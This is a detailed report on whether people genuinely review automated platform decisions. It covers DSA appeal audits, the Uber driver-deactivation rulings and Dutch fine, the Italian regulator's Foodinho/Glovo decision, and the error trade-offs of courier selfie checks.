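The value of a positive opinion depends on what the auditor did to reach it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in 2024. It covered the rules on recommendations, advertising and minors, but not those on complaints. The auditors used methods from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These methods can confirm that a control exists and works on the day of the check, but platforms change their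 software constantly.

The researchers also found that a platform could get a worse result if its auditors were open about gaps in their evidence. KPMG, which audited TikTok, admitted that it lacked the evidence to assess the platform's recommendation controls over the whole period, and it reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion after writing that they had validated how the platform distinguishes minors from adults, though they gave no method or accuracy figure. Solarova and colleagues add that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they audit.

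An auditor who checks compliance with Article 20(6) in the same way might read the complaints policy, confirm that the appeals team is suitably trained and watch a few reviewers at work. A platform could pass all these checks even if most complaints never reached the team.

The researchers recommend auditing recommendation systems differently, by simulating users and observing how the software responds. Applied to appeals, an auditor could submit complaints with known answers and count the wrong decisions. This would measure accuracy but could not show whether a person had reviewed the complaints, because a good language model might also answer correctly. To find that out, the auditor would need a random sample of real complaints from the whole year, with logs of who opened each one, what they saw, how long they spent on it and whether they ever departed from the software's suggestion.

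### What the Commission has done

The European Commission enforces these rules against the largest platforms. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, 2025). In the reported finding, the Commission did not accuse Meta of leaving complaints to software. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, preliminary findings are the last step before a possible penalty.

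In January 2026 Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, cited the HateAid study in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) and asked how the Commission reviews and enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave a written answer on user reporting and redress in February, apparently in reply. MLex's summary, *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026), reports that the Commission was monitoring the platforms and had ongoing actions against Meta and X. The summary mentions no method for checking that a person took part in complaint decisions.

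The Commission can demand information from platforms, and by KPMG's count it had made 58 formal requests under the Act by January 2026. Most concerned systemic risks, recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors. By requesting a sample of complaint logs, the Commission could check whether moderators had opened the complaints that TikTok decided after exactly 30 minutes and those that X decided within an hour.

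## Uber: a review called symbolic, and a fine for having none

Two cases against Uber depended on whether a person had really taken part in deactivating a driver's account. Both concern passenger drivers, but Article 22 of the GDPR also covers couriers. A courier who loses an Uber Eats account, for instance after a failed selfie check, loses income just as a driver does.

In the first case, a court doubted that Uber's reviewers did much, and in the second, a regulator found that Uber had no reviewers for several kinds of decision.

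### Two employees in Krakow

The first case involved four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon whose accounts Uber had closed for "fraudulent activity". The drivers denied the fraud, and nobody had reported it to the police. Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) took the case to court in Amsterdam. It complained that Uber had shown the drivers no evidence and given them no chance to appeal, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*.

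Uber answered that people had made these decisions. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the company had told the BBC it deactivated accounts only after a specialist team had reviewed them manually. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, and the law firm BDK Advokati, in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, describe the procedure that Uber presented in court:

1. Software looks for behaviour that may indicate fraud and alerts Uber's Operational Risk team.
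2. Members of the team, who work in Krakow, Poland, investigate the case under internal protocols.
3. Uber deactivates the driver only if two members of the team agree.

The legal scholars' blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explained that the argument was mostly about whether these decisions were "solely" automated. On 11 March 2021 the court accepted Uber's claim that two employees had to agree before an account was closed, and concluded that software had not made the decision alone.

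As with Meta's image banks, two reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long detour to inflate the fare. Both reviewers can confirm the detour from the map, but neither can see that the police had closed the usual road. Unless one of them asks the driver, both may wrongly uphold the flag.

A different group of drivers got the opposite result from the same court a few weeks later. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that on 14 April the court treated their dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to reopen their accounts within a week. Uber had not appeared in that case, so the court ruled by default without weighing the company's evidence about human review.

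### What the appeal court could not find

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the first court's finding about the Krakow team. It applied the 2018 test of a reviewer's authority and competence. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, it held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted in law as made by software alone.

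It missed three things in Uber's evidence:

- **A conversation with the driver.** Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side in any other way before closing their accounts.
- **The reviewers' qualifications.** Uber had not made clear what training or knowledge the employees had, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.
- **Examples of changed outcomes.** The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose accounts it had then kept open or closed on the strength of that conversation.

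In a conversation, the driver could have mentioned the closed road. Details of their training would have helped the court judge whether the employees could recognise a false alarm. If Uber had named drivers who kept their accounts after a review, the court would have known that the team sometimes disagreed with the software.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove its employees did more than approve every alert without reading it. It did not find that they had actually worked this way. Because Uber had to supply the proof, the drivers could win without knowing what happened in an office in Krakow. But Uber might also have lost with a conscientious team that kept poor records, or won with a careless team and a few well-chosen examples.

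Only three of the four drivers succeeded. According to BDK Advokati, the court found that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request for information. The court did not decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud, since its ruling concerned how Uber had reached its decisions.

The opposite result also appears online. WageIndicator's *April 2023* first gives the appeal court's reasoning about the symbolic review, but ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which was the first court's position. Eurofound (2023), like the lawyers' accounts, records that the appeal court rejected Uber's argument about a human in the loop.

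The drivers had already won this point when the EU's Court of Justice issued its SCHUFA ruling in December 2023. A driver in the same position today could also cite that ruling.

### The explanation Uber withheld

The drivers needed the court to call the decisions automated because they wanted to know how the software had flagged them as suspicious. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for their personal data and for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The appeal court limited the second right to decisions that software makes alone, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings.

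Oddly, this means that a driver who got only a symbolic review has a right under this provision to learn how the software came to suspect them, while a driver whose case a competent person properly examined may not. Metikoš points out that software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person takes the final step. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not solely automated.

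The court interpreted the right generously where it applies. Uber must disclose the factors behind the decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For instance, it might have to reveal that long detours counted for more than cancelled trips, but not the exact formula. Uber argued that disclosure would expose its trade secrets, but the court replied that this could not justify withholding everything.

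On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given the required explanation to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors that led to the decision.

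By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalty payments, at €4,000 a day for 146 days. The court refused to suspend or cap the payments, so the debt would grow until Uber complied. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model".

Uber also tried to argue again that people had made the decisions. Even if that had been true, the drivers still would not have known why the software flagged them, which they needed to know to contest the accusation.

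### From 171 French drivers to a Dutch fine

The second case began in June 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in September 2021. PPC Land puts the number of drivers at 171.

CNIL passed the case to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation and consults its counterparts. The Dutch authority began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

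The complaint covered several subjects and led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for unlawfully sending their data to the United States. On 21 August 2026 it announced the third fine, of €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers' accounts and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The authority has not published how much of that fine was for each violation.

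CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the decisions concerned: temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary blocks and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. The decisions date from 2018 to 2022, and the authority states that Uber has since stopped the practice.

The list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which is the decision that the Krakow team reviewed. The two cases therefore concern different steps of what Uber does about a suspicious driver or a poor rating:

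| Decision | What the court or regulator found | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | No human took part | The blocks were usually brief |
| Permanent deactivation for suspected fraud | For three drivers, Uber did not show that the review was more than symbolic | Specialist staff reviewed every case |
| Temporary block for low ratings | No human took part | Drivers could dispute suspensions |
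| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | No human took part | Uber never automated these decisions |

### Uber's answer

Uber strongly disagrees with the fine and calls it disproportionate. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension.

Uber and CNIL seem to disagree mainly about how much the temporary blocks for fraud matter. Uber stresses that the blocks were usually short and that it did not permanently deactivate these drivers without human review. But drivers cannot earn anything through Uber during a block, and losing a few days' income can be serious for someone with rent to pay. CNIL notes that the decisions significantly affected drivers for this reason.

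The regulator found that software made some of the decisions to permanently deactivate accounts for low ratings, which Uber denies. The company's records should help to settle this factual dispute on appeal. If an employee considered each case before the account closed, Uber should be able to show who did so and when.

Uber also argues that few people were affected, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine would come to about €6.5 million for each of them, which sounds disproportionate. But the count of 126 covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out everyone the software blocked for suspected fraud. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

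The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for this type of violation, and regulators do not set them at a fixed amount per driver. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum.

Uber takes in that much in about a week. Profit and free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, are better measures of the fine's effect on the company. Uber (2026) reported $2.5 billion of free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company needs about five weeks to generate the $966 million.

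Uber may never pay the full amount. Vimal (2026) confirms in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* that the company has appealed. It is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled in court or were still being challenged by companies.

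### Proving that nobody looked

Proving that a company had no human review is easier than proving that its review was nominal, because a regulator can examine how the system works. If the system closes drivers' accounts as soon as their ratings fall below a threshold, before any employee can step in, then nobody reviewed any of the closures made this way.

A nominal review involves an employee, a procedure and probably a record of a click. Someone then has to find out what the employee considered, which may differ from case to case. The drivers had to go through two courts to establish that Uber's evidence was insufficient, and they succeeded for only three people. Two of the three then had to return to court because Uber withheld information about the software.

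The absence of a review is easier to prove than a symbolic review, but it was not punished more quickly. The Dutch investigation took more than five years from its start to the fine, whereas the appeal court ruled about two years after the first judgment. Both processes are too slow to help a driver who needs an account back this month.

If Uber proves on appeal that an employee approved the permanent deactivations for low ratings, the regulator's finding that nobody took part would no longer hold for those decisions. The question would then be what the employee had actually done, as it was over Krakow.

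### What a company might do next

The cheapest response to the fine would be to have someone confirm each decision with a click, which would only replace no review with a nominal one. Uber's €584,000 in penalty payments was less than a thousandth of the later fine. The two amounts punished different violations, since the payments were for withholding information from two drivers, not for the symbolic review itself. Still, a finance department comparing them might conclude that a poor review is much safer than none.

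A proper review of low ratings would not take long. If an employee spent an hour on each of the 126 drivers deactivated in 2021, the work would take less than four weeks. The employee would need more than the average rating, which only confirms that the driver is below the threshold. Passengers may have marked the driver down because of traffic, the price of the trip or prejudice. To find out, the employee would have to read the comments, look for patterns and ask the driver.

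Suspected fraud is harder because waiting for a person to review the case before blocking a driver can cost money if the driver is cheating. But Uber could respond to some alerts without stopping all of the driver's income. For example, it could withhold the disputed part of a fare and let the driver keep working until someone has checked the trip. When a case needs an immediate block, a short deadline for the review would limit the damage.

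The appeal ruling shows companies what better evidence would look like. They can train their reviewers, have them speak to drivers, and record how often a conversation saves an account. This would help drivers if the reviewers are free to act on what they hear, but a company could also stage much of it, with a scripted phone call and a few reversals to present in court. A judge would learn more from a random sample of cases than from examples the company had picked.

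The narrow reading of Article 15 gives companies another reason to make their review convincing, since they may then owe drivers less information about the software. This leaves a driver worse off if the reviewer trusts the fraud alert without knowing how it works. The Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 could change these incentives again.

### What the drivers received

The drivers in the 2021 default case won the most direct remedy, an order to reopen their accounts. The court also awarded €3,536.89 in costs. The three drivers who won on appeal in 2023 gained a right to information instead. Two of them were also owed penalty payments, €292,000 each if split equally, because Uber had disobeyed the court, not as compensation for lost work. The fourth driver's request failed.

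The fine goes to the Dutch state, and the French drivers have received none of it. CNIL informed them of the outcome, but they would need a separate claim to get compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action. Some of the drivers may have been waiting since 2018 to be compensated for lost income.

Another group is already seeking damages from Uber over pay and the allocation of rides, not closed accounts. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its Dutch court summons, claims that Uber's software makes these decisions unlawfully without human involvement. The foundation represents drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK. A preliminary estimate it commissioned from the economic consultancy Oxera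 found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

Uber could hardly solve that problem by hiring reviewers. It handled 4.1 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 44 million a day, and every trip involves a choice of driver and a price. If the court agrees that Article 22 covers these decisions, Uber will have to change how its software distributes work and pay, or show that one of the article's exceptions applies, which the foundation denies.

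## Glovo in Italy: how a regulator tested a claim of human review

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a courier for the Spanish delivery platform Glovo, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later, Glovo sent his account a message headed "Important: account deactivated". Glovo wrote that it sometimes had to act when users did not behave correctly, and that it had closed his account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family made the message public.

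Galassi had worked for Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy. Foodinho told the Italian data protection authority that an employee, not an automatic system, had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The company said the system had then sent the message automatically, and it attributed the message to human error.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the regulator's decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). The judges in Amsterdam had relied on what Uber submitted about its team in Krakow, but the Italian inspectors visited Foodinho three times between December 2022 and July 2023 and had its staff open the platform in front of them. They also obtained the data behind an expert report that Foodinho offered as evidence that people activated and deactivated couriers' accounts.

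### Whose error the message was

On the evening of 2 October, Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency report that the victim of the accident had been delivering for Glovo. At 9:01 the next morning, a manager in the operations team told an employee to set the victim's account to "disabled" and leave a note, "as with the others". The system required a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the recorded reason was "other".

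The system sent the same text every time an account changed status, whatever the reason. The employee who disabled the account did not know how the system generated these e-mails, because the Spanish parent company was responsible for them. The authority therefore rejected the explanation of human error. The employee had followed an instruction, and the system had worked as configured. Foodinho had blamed a person for a message they had not written, which is a small example of a moral crumple zone.

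The manager's words also suggested to the authority that the company had handled similar cases in this way before.

Foodinho sent the same message to living couriers, even though it reopened accounts if a courier explained a suspicious incident convincingly or uploaded a missing document. The standard message did not mention this. A courier with an expired document would get one e-mail asking for a replacement and another saying that Glovo had closed the account for a breach of its terms. A courier who believed the second e-mail might have given up on getting the account reopened.

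Foodinho argued that it had signed up 120,857 couriers since 2016 and could not avoid standard messages. The authority did not object to standard messages, but it wanted different ones for different situations, with instructions for getting an account back. The company also argued that data protection law does not cover the dead. The authority answered that Italian law lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights, and that its investigation concerned all of Foodinho's couriers anyway.

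In February 2024 Foodinho submitted new drafts, including one for accidents. They were in English, and the company had not used them by the time the authority decided the case nine months later.

### A score that decided who could work

Before looking at closed accounts, the authority examined how Foodinho distributed work. Every courier had an "excellence score" from 0 to 5, based on the last 28 days on which he or she had used the platform. Recent days counted more. The score had four parameters, whose weights differed from city to city:

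| Parameter | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Number of orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Time worked in the six busiest hours of the week | 17% |
| No show | Booked slots for which the courier did not check in | 5% |

The busiest hours were generally Saturday and Sunday dinner. Suppose a courier in Florence scores 4 for contribution, 4 for customer rating and 5 for reliability in turning up, but never works at weekends and so scores 0 for high-demand slots. Leaving aside the extra weight for recent days, the total is:

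0.45 × 4 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.37

A colleague with the same record who also works every weekend evening gets 4.22.

The software then rescaled the scores within each city. If the lowest score was 4 and the highest was 5, it stretched that range to run from 0 to 5, so a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1. A courier who did good work could therefore get a poor score if everyone else did slightly better.

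New slots opened for booking on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and couriers with higher scores could book first. Foodinho maintained that couriers freely chose when to work, but its own booking figures showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day. Couriers with low scores could not get these slots and lost the orders that came with them.

Another algorithm assigned the orders within each slot. It considered the courier's vehicle and position, the distance to the restaurant or shop and from there to the customer, and the battery level of the courier's phone. The authority concluded that software alone made both kinds of decision, and that these decisions significantly affected couriers by increasing or reducing their opportunities to work.

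The inspectors also found a separate "rating" in the database, which Foodinho's representatives could not explain at first. It belonged to a way of organising deliveries that Glovo did not use in Italy, and since 2021 the system had given every Italian courier a value of 4.5. The rating did no obvious harm, but Foodinho learned of it only through the inspection, so it could hardly have supervised that data before then.

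### Blocks and the two letters

Foodinho distinguished between blocking an account and deactivating it. Software blocked an account when the courier met a preset condition, such as holding too much of the customers' cash, reaching an earnings limit, having an expired document or missing a compulsory training course. The courier received an automatic e-mail with instructions. People became involved only afterwards, when they checked the courier's documents and reopened the account.

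Deactivation took longer:

1. Foodinho e-mails the courier about a suspected fraud or other violation and suspends the account.
2. The courier has six days to reply.
3. If there is no reply, Foodinho sends a second e-mail, known internally as the termination letter, and closes the account.
4. If the courier replies, the operations team considers the explanation and either reopens the account or sends the termination letter.

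On paper, this is better than the procedure Uber described in Amsterdam, because a courier could respond before losing the account for good. But the courier stopped earning as soon as Foodinho sent the first e-mail, and anyone who overlooked it for a week lost the account without a hearing. Even for couriers who replied, the procedure's value depended on whether the operations team was ever persuaded.

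In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and recorded 53,861 blocks. It had 36,545 active couriers that year, counting anyone who had delivered at least one order. Blocks outnumbered active couriers, so Foodinho must have blocked some people more than once or blocked many inactive accounts.

### A search that could find only people

The company's experts studied deactivations from 1 March to 20 December 2022. They selected the cases with a query on Foodinho's database, and the authority obtained the text of that query. One condition was that the record contain an e-mail address in the format used for operators, the staff who handled accounts.

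The query left out automatic deactivations because they had no operator's address, so its result was no evidence that people were always involved. If Foodinho had closed 100 accounts, 60 through its staff and 40 through software alone, the query would have returned only the 60, and the experts would have found a person behind every one. If staff had closed only five of the 100, the experts would still have found a person behind every account the query returned.

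The experts could have avoided the problem by selecting every deactivation and then counting those without an operator. Even then, an operator's address would show only that someone had used a staff account to close the courier's account, not what that person had considered. An employee disabled Galassi's account by hand during the period the experts studied. If the employee's address had the usual format, the experts probably counted Galassi's case as evidence of human involvement.

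### How many cases people had to handle

The experts also argued from the workload. They found 3,768 deactivations in their period, a number low enough for people to have handled, and took this as confirmation that people had. The authority compared their figure with the totals from Foodinho's platform:

| Cases | Total | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivations in the expert report | 3,768 | 295 | 12.8 |
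| All deactivations in 2022 | 6,369 | 365 | 17.4 |
| All deactivations and blocks in 2022 | 60,230 | 365 | 165 |

The actual deactivation rate was 37% higher than the experts' figure, and the authority thought that the blocks should also count toward the staff's workload.

The difference in periods probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts counted 2,601 fewer deactivations than the total for the year, but their period left out only 70 days. If all the missing deactivations had happened on those days, Foodinho would have closed 37 accounts a day, almost three times the rate in the rest of the year. The query more likely excluded some cases from within the period. Software may have closed those accounts, or staff with addresses in another format may have done so. The authority did not establish how many accounts fell into each group.

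The higher figure of 165 a day also needs some caution, because it doesn't prove that nobody could have reviewed the cases properly. Software imposed the blocks, so a person had work to do only if the courier sent something in. Even if every case needed review, ten employees working eight hours every day could have spent 29 minutes on each, though a single employee would have had less than three.

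A higher average than the experts assumed undermines their argument, which was already weak. A small workload shows that people could have made the decisions, but software can also close 13 accounts a day. Foodinho replied that even a higher average confirmed the value of human intervention. The authority did not find this relevant, since the experts had relied on the volume being low.

### Changed scores and impossible speeds

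Foodinho also cited manual changes as proof of "significant" supervision of the excellence score. The experts had found 198 such changes in seven days, or about 28 a day for the whole of Italy. The authority considered this far too few for a system that managed thousands of couriers.

The regulator also had a stronger objection, which was that the changes altered scores or slots after the software had done its work, and nobody took part in calculating the scores. Some changes increased the number of couriers who could work in a slot. That may have helped many people find work, but it did not involve checking whether anyone's score was right.

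Couriers had little chance of getting a mistake corrected, so a small number of corrections is weak evidence that the scores were mostly accurate. They could see how many customers had given them a thumbs-down, but not which customers or for which orders. A courier who suspected that a customer had blamed him for a restaurant's delay could only send the support team a general complaint. Foodinho did not tell the authority how it handled such complaints or how they ended.

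The experts had also examined the documents that couriers submit when they join. They calculated the average rate at which documents were approved and concluded that people could have worked at that speed. The authority looked at the detailed data and found peaks well above the speed that the experts considered possible for a person.

An average can hide hours in which someone approved more documents than they could have checked. Suppose a person can check at most 60 documents an hour. If the records show 320 approvals in an eight-hour day, the average is 40 an hour, which looks plausible. But if 200 of those approvals date from a single hour, one person cannot have checked all 200 documents in that time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the person reading the documents earlier and entering the approvals all at once. The experts would have had to look at the busiest hours to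 find out.

### People who closed accounts without instructions

The data behind the expert report also contradicted Foodinho's statement that it never deactivated couriers' accounts for turning down work, which Italian law forbids. The company's system did list "many reassignments" and "bad rating" as possible reasons for closing an account. A reassignment is an order that a courier refuses, or cancels after accepting it. Foodinho said these reasons were listed only because Glovo used the same software in other countries. But in the file the experts used, staff had entered "reassignments" as the reason for some disconnections.

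Foodinho had also told the authority that outside call centres only helped couriers to join and answered their questions during deliveries. The file showed that employees of two outside companies, Comdata and Trizma, had deactivated couriers in numerous cases. Garante Privacy found no evidence that anyone had given them instructions for this. A person did take part in these cases, but had no guidance on when to use the power to close an account, and the 2018 test requires competence as well as authority.

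During the proceedings, Foodinho stopped using Trizma in Italy and gave Comdata's staff further instructions. It also removed the two disputed reasons from its system.

For some kinds of deactivation, the authority doubted that a reviewer had anything to decide. One rule was meant to catch couriers who used bots to book slots, and the software flagged anyone who booked slots for different days less than a second apart. Another applied when someone used two accounts in different cities at the same time, which suggested that the courier had given one to somebody else.

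The authority may have gone a little too far here. A person can't book two slots in half a second, but a reviewer could still ask whether someone had stolen the courier's password or whether the system had recorded the wrong time. The reviewer would have had to contact the courier and be willing to believe the answer. Foodinho could have supported its case by showing how many couriers replied to the first letter and how many of them got their accounts back.

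### What the authority concluded

The authority concluded that Foodinho had merely asserted a "manual verification" of deactivations, without any evidence that it affected the decision. The authority did not rule out that people had played some part. Like Uber in Amsterdam, the company had to prove that its review was meaningful and failed to do so.

The authority therefore treated four types of decision as solely automated: the excellence score, the assignment of orders, the blocks and some of the deactivations. It relied on the 2018 European guidelines and on the SCHUFA ruling, which it read as support for a broad definition of a "decision".

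Foodinho also argued that even if its decisions were automated, Article 22 allows them when they are necessary for a contract. The authority agreed that this exception applied, but Foodinho had not provided the safeguards it requires, such as human intervention for couriers who ask for it. If couriers had been able to reach someone with the power to correct a mistake, Foodinho would have had less need to prove that people were already involved.

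The company also argued that the Italian authority had no jurisdiction because the platform belonged to its Spanish parent. The authority replied that Foodinho was responsible for what the software did in Italy because it signed the contracts with the couriers and decided how to use their data. Otherwise, a subsidiary could have said its parent was responsible whenever its own staff did not know how the system worked, as happened with the message to Galassi.

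### Two fines and a long detour through the courts

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million, about €137 for each courier active in 2022. Foodinho could settle by paying half within the appeal period. The fine also covered many other violations, such as collecting couriers' locations while the app ran in the background, so the share that concerned human review is unknown.

The authority also ordered the company to:

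- rewrite the messages about blocked and deactivated accounts
- give couriers a right to human intervention, with trained staff who are free to disregard the algorithm's output
- check the accuracy of its algorithms regularly
- prevent customer feedback from leading to discrimination
- stop excluding couriers, or giving them less work, because they had refused orders
- stop using facial recognition on couriers and delete the data

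Under the order on human intervention, Foodinho may still let software decide, as long as a courier can then get a person to look at the case. This is narrower than the duty Eurofound (2024) describes in its summary, which is to have trained operators verify the algorithms' decisions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the authority's deadline for most of the changes was later extended from 60 to 150 days.

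The authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in a similar order on 10 June 2021, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. Couriers had no right at the time to human intervention over the excellence score or the assignment of orders, and the authority told Foodinho to introduce one. In 2024 the authority increased the new fine partly because the company had made no significant changes since 2021.

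The 2021 decision's history in court helps explain this failure. A Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022. *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, an Italian legal commentary on what appears to be the same case, reports that the court annulled the decision outright because it believed it had no power to change the amount of the fine. Italy's Supreme Court overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho then failed to resume the case before the competent court, and the 2021 decision became final.

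All three inspections took place during the 17 months when the first order was annulled, so Foodinho was not openly defying a valid order. But most of the practices were still going on when the second decision came, more than a year after the Supreme Court's ruling.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on the 2024 fine. In related cases, Italian labour courts have agreed with the authority that Foodinho used fully automated systems to make decisions about its couriers. A Palermo court reached this conclusion in 2023, and a Turin court did so in March 2024. The Palermo court noted that Foodinho had not proved the human intervention it claimed, and that people would in any case only have entered data or started the system, leaving the final decision to software. In another 2023 case, a Palermo court found three of the four parameters of the excellence score discriminatory, all except the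 customer rating.

### The score disappears, and so do the records

Foodinho abolished its reward system for couriers, apparently the excellence score, in May 2025. The extended deadlines were running out around then, though the company may have had other reasons. It also deleted its data on couriers' past shifts.

The deletion came to light in a lawsuit by four couriers who want a Milan court to recognise them as employees and award them unpaid wages and contributions for 2019 to 2025. The court had ordered Foodinho to produce the shift data. At a hearing in January 2026, the company's general manager for Italy testified that its privacy officer had told it to delete everything, according to the hearing record reported in LaPresse's *Glovo in tribunale* (2026). He could not remember the officer's name, and he did not know how the abolished reward system had worked, having taken up his post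 in September 2025.

The couriers' lawyer, Giulia Druetta, called the explanation implausible because Foodinho had submitted the same kind of data in an identical case. Data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and the authority had criticised Foodinho for keeping some data too long. But without records of which shifts they tried to book and which they got, couriers may never be able to prove that they lost work because of a low score.

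In February 2026 Milan prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial supervision on suspicion of exploiting couriers, who received an average of €2.50 per delivery, according to Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026). Open's *Almeno 14 euro all'ora, aumenti di 200 euro al mese* (2026) reports a similar measure against Deliveroo later that month. In August the prosecutor approved Deliveroo's commitments on pay and safety, according to Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026). But the prosecutors asked the judge to reject Glovo's plan for ending the supervision because they believed it would let the company keep underpaying its couriers (Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026)).

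## Selfie checks on couriers and the people behind them

Delivery companies ask couriers for selfies because one person can open an account and let somebody else work under it. The person who rents the account may have no right to work in the country, and so can hardly complain to the company or the police. This lets the account holder keep a large share of their pay. Foodinho told the Italian regulator that it introduced face checks to combat *caporalato*, the illegal brokering of exploited labour. Uber's check also serves to meet British licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*.

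### From two photographs to a decision

The software compares a live photo with a reference photo. Uber Eats uses the courier's profile picture as the reference. Glovo's Italian system, supplied by the American company Jumio, first had couriers scan an identity document and take a selfie. If the two matched, the selfie became the reference for later random checks. The software also has to recognise when someone holds a printed photo of the account holder up to the camera.

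Uber's check runs on Microsoft software that converts a face into a set of points, as MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) explains. Thick facial hair can hide the chin, and poor light makes edges hard to find. Such software typically scores how similar two faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, the courier can start work. If not, the company may ask for another selfie, send both photos to a person or block the account.

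Uber Eats couriers in the UK can choose whether software or people compare their photos. *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) summarises the procedure as Uber described it. If the software finds a mismatch, three reviewers look at the photos, and the courier fails the check if at least two agree that the faces differ. Couriers who choose human review go straight to this stage. Uber Eats allows registered substitutes, so after a first failure it asks the courier to register anyone standing in for them. In 2021, a second failure led to deactivation unless the courier appealed successfully.

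### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose couriers take 10,000 selfies a day, and in 100 cases the person holding the phone is not the account holder. The scores run from 0 to 100, and all the figures are invented:

| Threshold | Account holders flagged | Other people flagged | Other people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 75 | 99 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 495 | 98 | 2 |

At a threshold of 75, the software wrongly flags only 1% of account holders. Yet more than half of the people it flags are using their own accounts, because honest couriers far outnumber people using someone else's. Raising the threshold to 90 catches eight more people on someone else's account but flags almost 400 more honest couriers.

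Human reviewers can clear these false positives. Uber told MIT Technology Review that at least two people check every mismatch and that this takes less than 25 seconds. At that speed, one team could handle all 593 flags in about four hours, so a strict threshold would add little work for reviewers. But if they wrongly confirm one in ten of the false positives, about 50 honest couriers a day would fail the check at a threshold of 90, compared with about 10 at 75. Reviewers also can't catch the people in the last column, because the software never sends those photos for review.

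Frequent checks also make a false mismatch more likely. With an error rate of 1%, a courier who takes 43 selfies has a 35% chance of at least one false mismatch, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as couriers who have cheap phones or work at night.

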